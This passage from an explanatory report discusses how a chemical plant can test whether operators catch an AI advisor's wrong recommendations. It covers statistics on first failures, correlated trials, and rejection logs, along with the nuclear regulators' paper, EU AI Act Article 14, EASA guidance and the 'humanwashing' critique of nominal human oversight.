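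How low the limit needs to be depends on how often the advisor is wrong and how much harm its wrong advice could do. If it is wrong once in 100 recommendations and operators follow at most 9.5% of its wrong advice, they act on a wrong recommendation at most about once in 1,050 recommendations. That could be good enough for advice that slightly affects the steam bill, but not for advice that could destroy a vessel.

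These figures apply only when all the trials are of one kind. Thirty trials divided equally among the three causes in the previous table give only ten for each, and ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 26%. If the plant reported only the combined result, it could easily miss a serious weakness with unseen inputs.

### Each operator's first failure

The 149 trials can't come from giving ten operators 15 wrong recommendations each, because the first wrong recommendation changes how an operator treats the later ones. In the second Berlin experiment, 20.4% of the students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

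If those two rates applied to the ten operators, they would follow 20% of their first wrong recommendations and 4.5% of the other 140, or 5.5% overall. That average would hide most of the danger of the first failure, when the operator is least prepared.

Repeated trials are not independent for another reason. A careful operator tends to catch most errors and a careless one to miss most, so several results from one person tell the plant less than the same number from different people. If *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ the correlation between results from the same person, *n* trials are worth roughly

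*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five operators, six trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 30 trials are worth about 12. If nobody fails, the rate could still be 22%.

Each operator therefore provides one result for a first failure, or each crew does if its members decide together. A plant with 30 operators in crews of three would then have only ten results. Word can spread after the first session, so the plant should test all its crews within a few days and explain the errors only when everyone has finished.

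Operators who have rehearsed wrong advice in training will be at least somewhat prepared for it in the test, as they will be when the advisor goes into service. The test should use kinds of error that the rehearsals left out, so that it doesn't merely check whether operators remember an exercise.

Few plants can show a rate below 2% on their own. Five plants with 30 operators each could do so together, provided that each operator decides alone and the plants use the same advisor with similar displays and training. Results from later failures are still worth recording separately. They show how experienced operators perform, and they may be the only results available when a plant tests a new software release on the same people.

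### What the rules ask for

None of the general rules on human oversight described here sets a maximum failure rate for operators. The document most applicable to a control room is the 2024 paper by the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, which is neither a requirement nor guidance. In it, the regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the systems work. Where a failure would be serious, they divide systems by whether people can verify the output within a reasonable time before anyone acts on it.

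If operators have time to check the advice, the regulators expect a robust verification process. If they don't, either the AI has to work properly or a more reliable system has to limit the damage when it doesn't. The same advisor can give both kinds of advice. An operator has days to check a report of fouling but perhaps only a minute or two to check advice about a failing coolant supply. A plant should therefore classify each type of recommendation separately.

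The regulators also list questions about trust and handover, including how much people need to know about the system, how they or the AI will recognise that someone has to intervene, and when they can return control to the AI. They add that people need an interface with "all the relevant information" for every function they perform. If verification is one of the operator's functions, an interface that doesn't show a necessary reading on any screen would not meet this requirement.

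The European Union's AI Act will be binding. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of its section on human oversight, which requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
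- disregard or override it
- stop it safely.

The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is those meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

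Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, but not chemical plants in general. The new regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as assisting users or optimising performance, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that an advisor's failure endangers nobody because an operator has to accept each recommendation, but the supplier would need evidence that operators catch the wrong ones.

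Some of Article 14's requirements are easy to meet without making oversight effective. Training can make operators aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment it did not stop students from following wrong instructions. A stop button is little use to an operator who sees no reason to press it. The strongest requirement is that oversight be effective, and an acceptance test is a direct way to show that it is.

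The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing more detailed guidance for aviation. It divides AI into assistance for people (Level 1), cooperation between people and AI (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). An advisor that only recommends would probably be Level 1 or 2. The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers those two levels, including systems that make decisions under human oversight. The proposed third issue, released for comment, adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

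EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into rules. It published draft specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the specifications cover human factors for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to specific areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, links the work to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed. Designers can use these documents now, but the details will probably change.

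### When the overseer has no real control

All these rules rely to some extent on a person who oversees the AI. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that naming such a person can make a system look safe when the person has no real effect on its decisions. They compare this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". It made sense for remotely operated machines, where a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions back, but people also use it for someone who is merely kept informed. When a company says that a human is in the loop, listeners may think that person has control when they only receive information. Companies can benefit legally from this confusion. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European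 data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside those rules.

They also argue that decision systems contain no real loop, because the result of a decision doesn't routinely return to the sources of the information. This point doesn't fit a control room well, since an operator who cuts the feed sees the temperature respond and can change course. But the loop is incomplete if no screen displays the readings that show the effect, and an operator who accepts every recommendation controls nothing, however good the displays are.

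Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. This is a concern when an advisor reads far more data than its operator. The earlier example of 10,000 recommendations shows how accuracy can fall if the operator rejects everything the better check flags.

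| | Advisor alone | With the operator's check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 500 | 150 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 475 |
| **Total errors** | **500** | **625** |

Total errors rise by a quarter, but the check still reduces harm if following wrong advice is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That is likely in a plant where wrong advice can wreck equipment and a rejected warning usually means a short delay, so accuracy alone is the wrong measure. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that people who have responsibility without the power to prevent harm create an illusion of control.

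*Humanwashing* is an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it asks the right question of anyone who claims that a person makes a system safer: what effect does the person have, and what is the evidence? An organisation chart or a signed training record does not answer that. A plant would need to show that:

- operators had the time, the authority and the necessary readings to reject each type of recommendation
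- they rejected wrong advice in unannounced trials, including advice based on faulty unseen inputs
- the plant suffered less harm with their decisions than it would have if it had followed all the advice.

Engineers can test the last point without using up any operator's first experience of a failure by replaying the acceptance-test scenarios with the software set to accept every recommendation. They then compare the resulting damage with the damage that occurred when operators made the decisions.

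Service records can add to this evidence, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the advisor gives 2,000 recommendations a year, 1% of them wrong, and operators catch 70% of the errors. They should reject about 14 wrong recommendations a year. If the log shows no rejections, either the advisor is much better than expected or the operators are approving everything. Engineers can find out which by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations against the later state of the plant, such as whether the exchanger was fouled when maintenance staff opened it.
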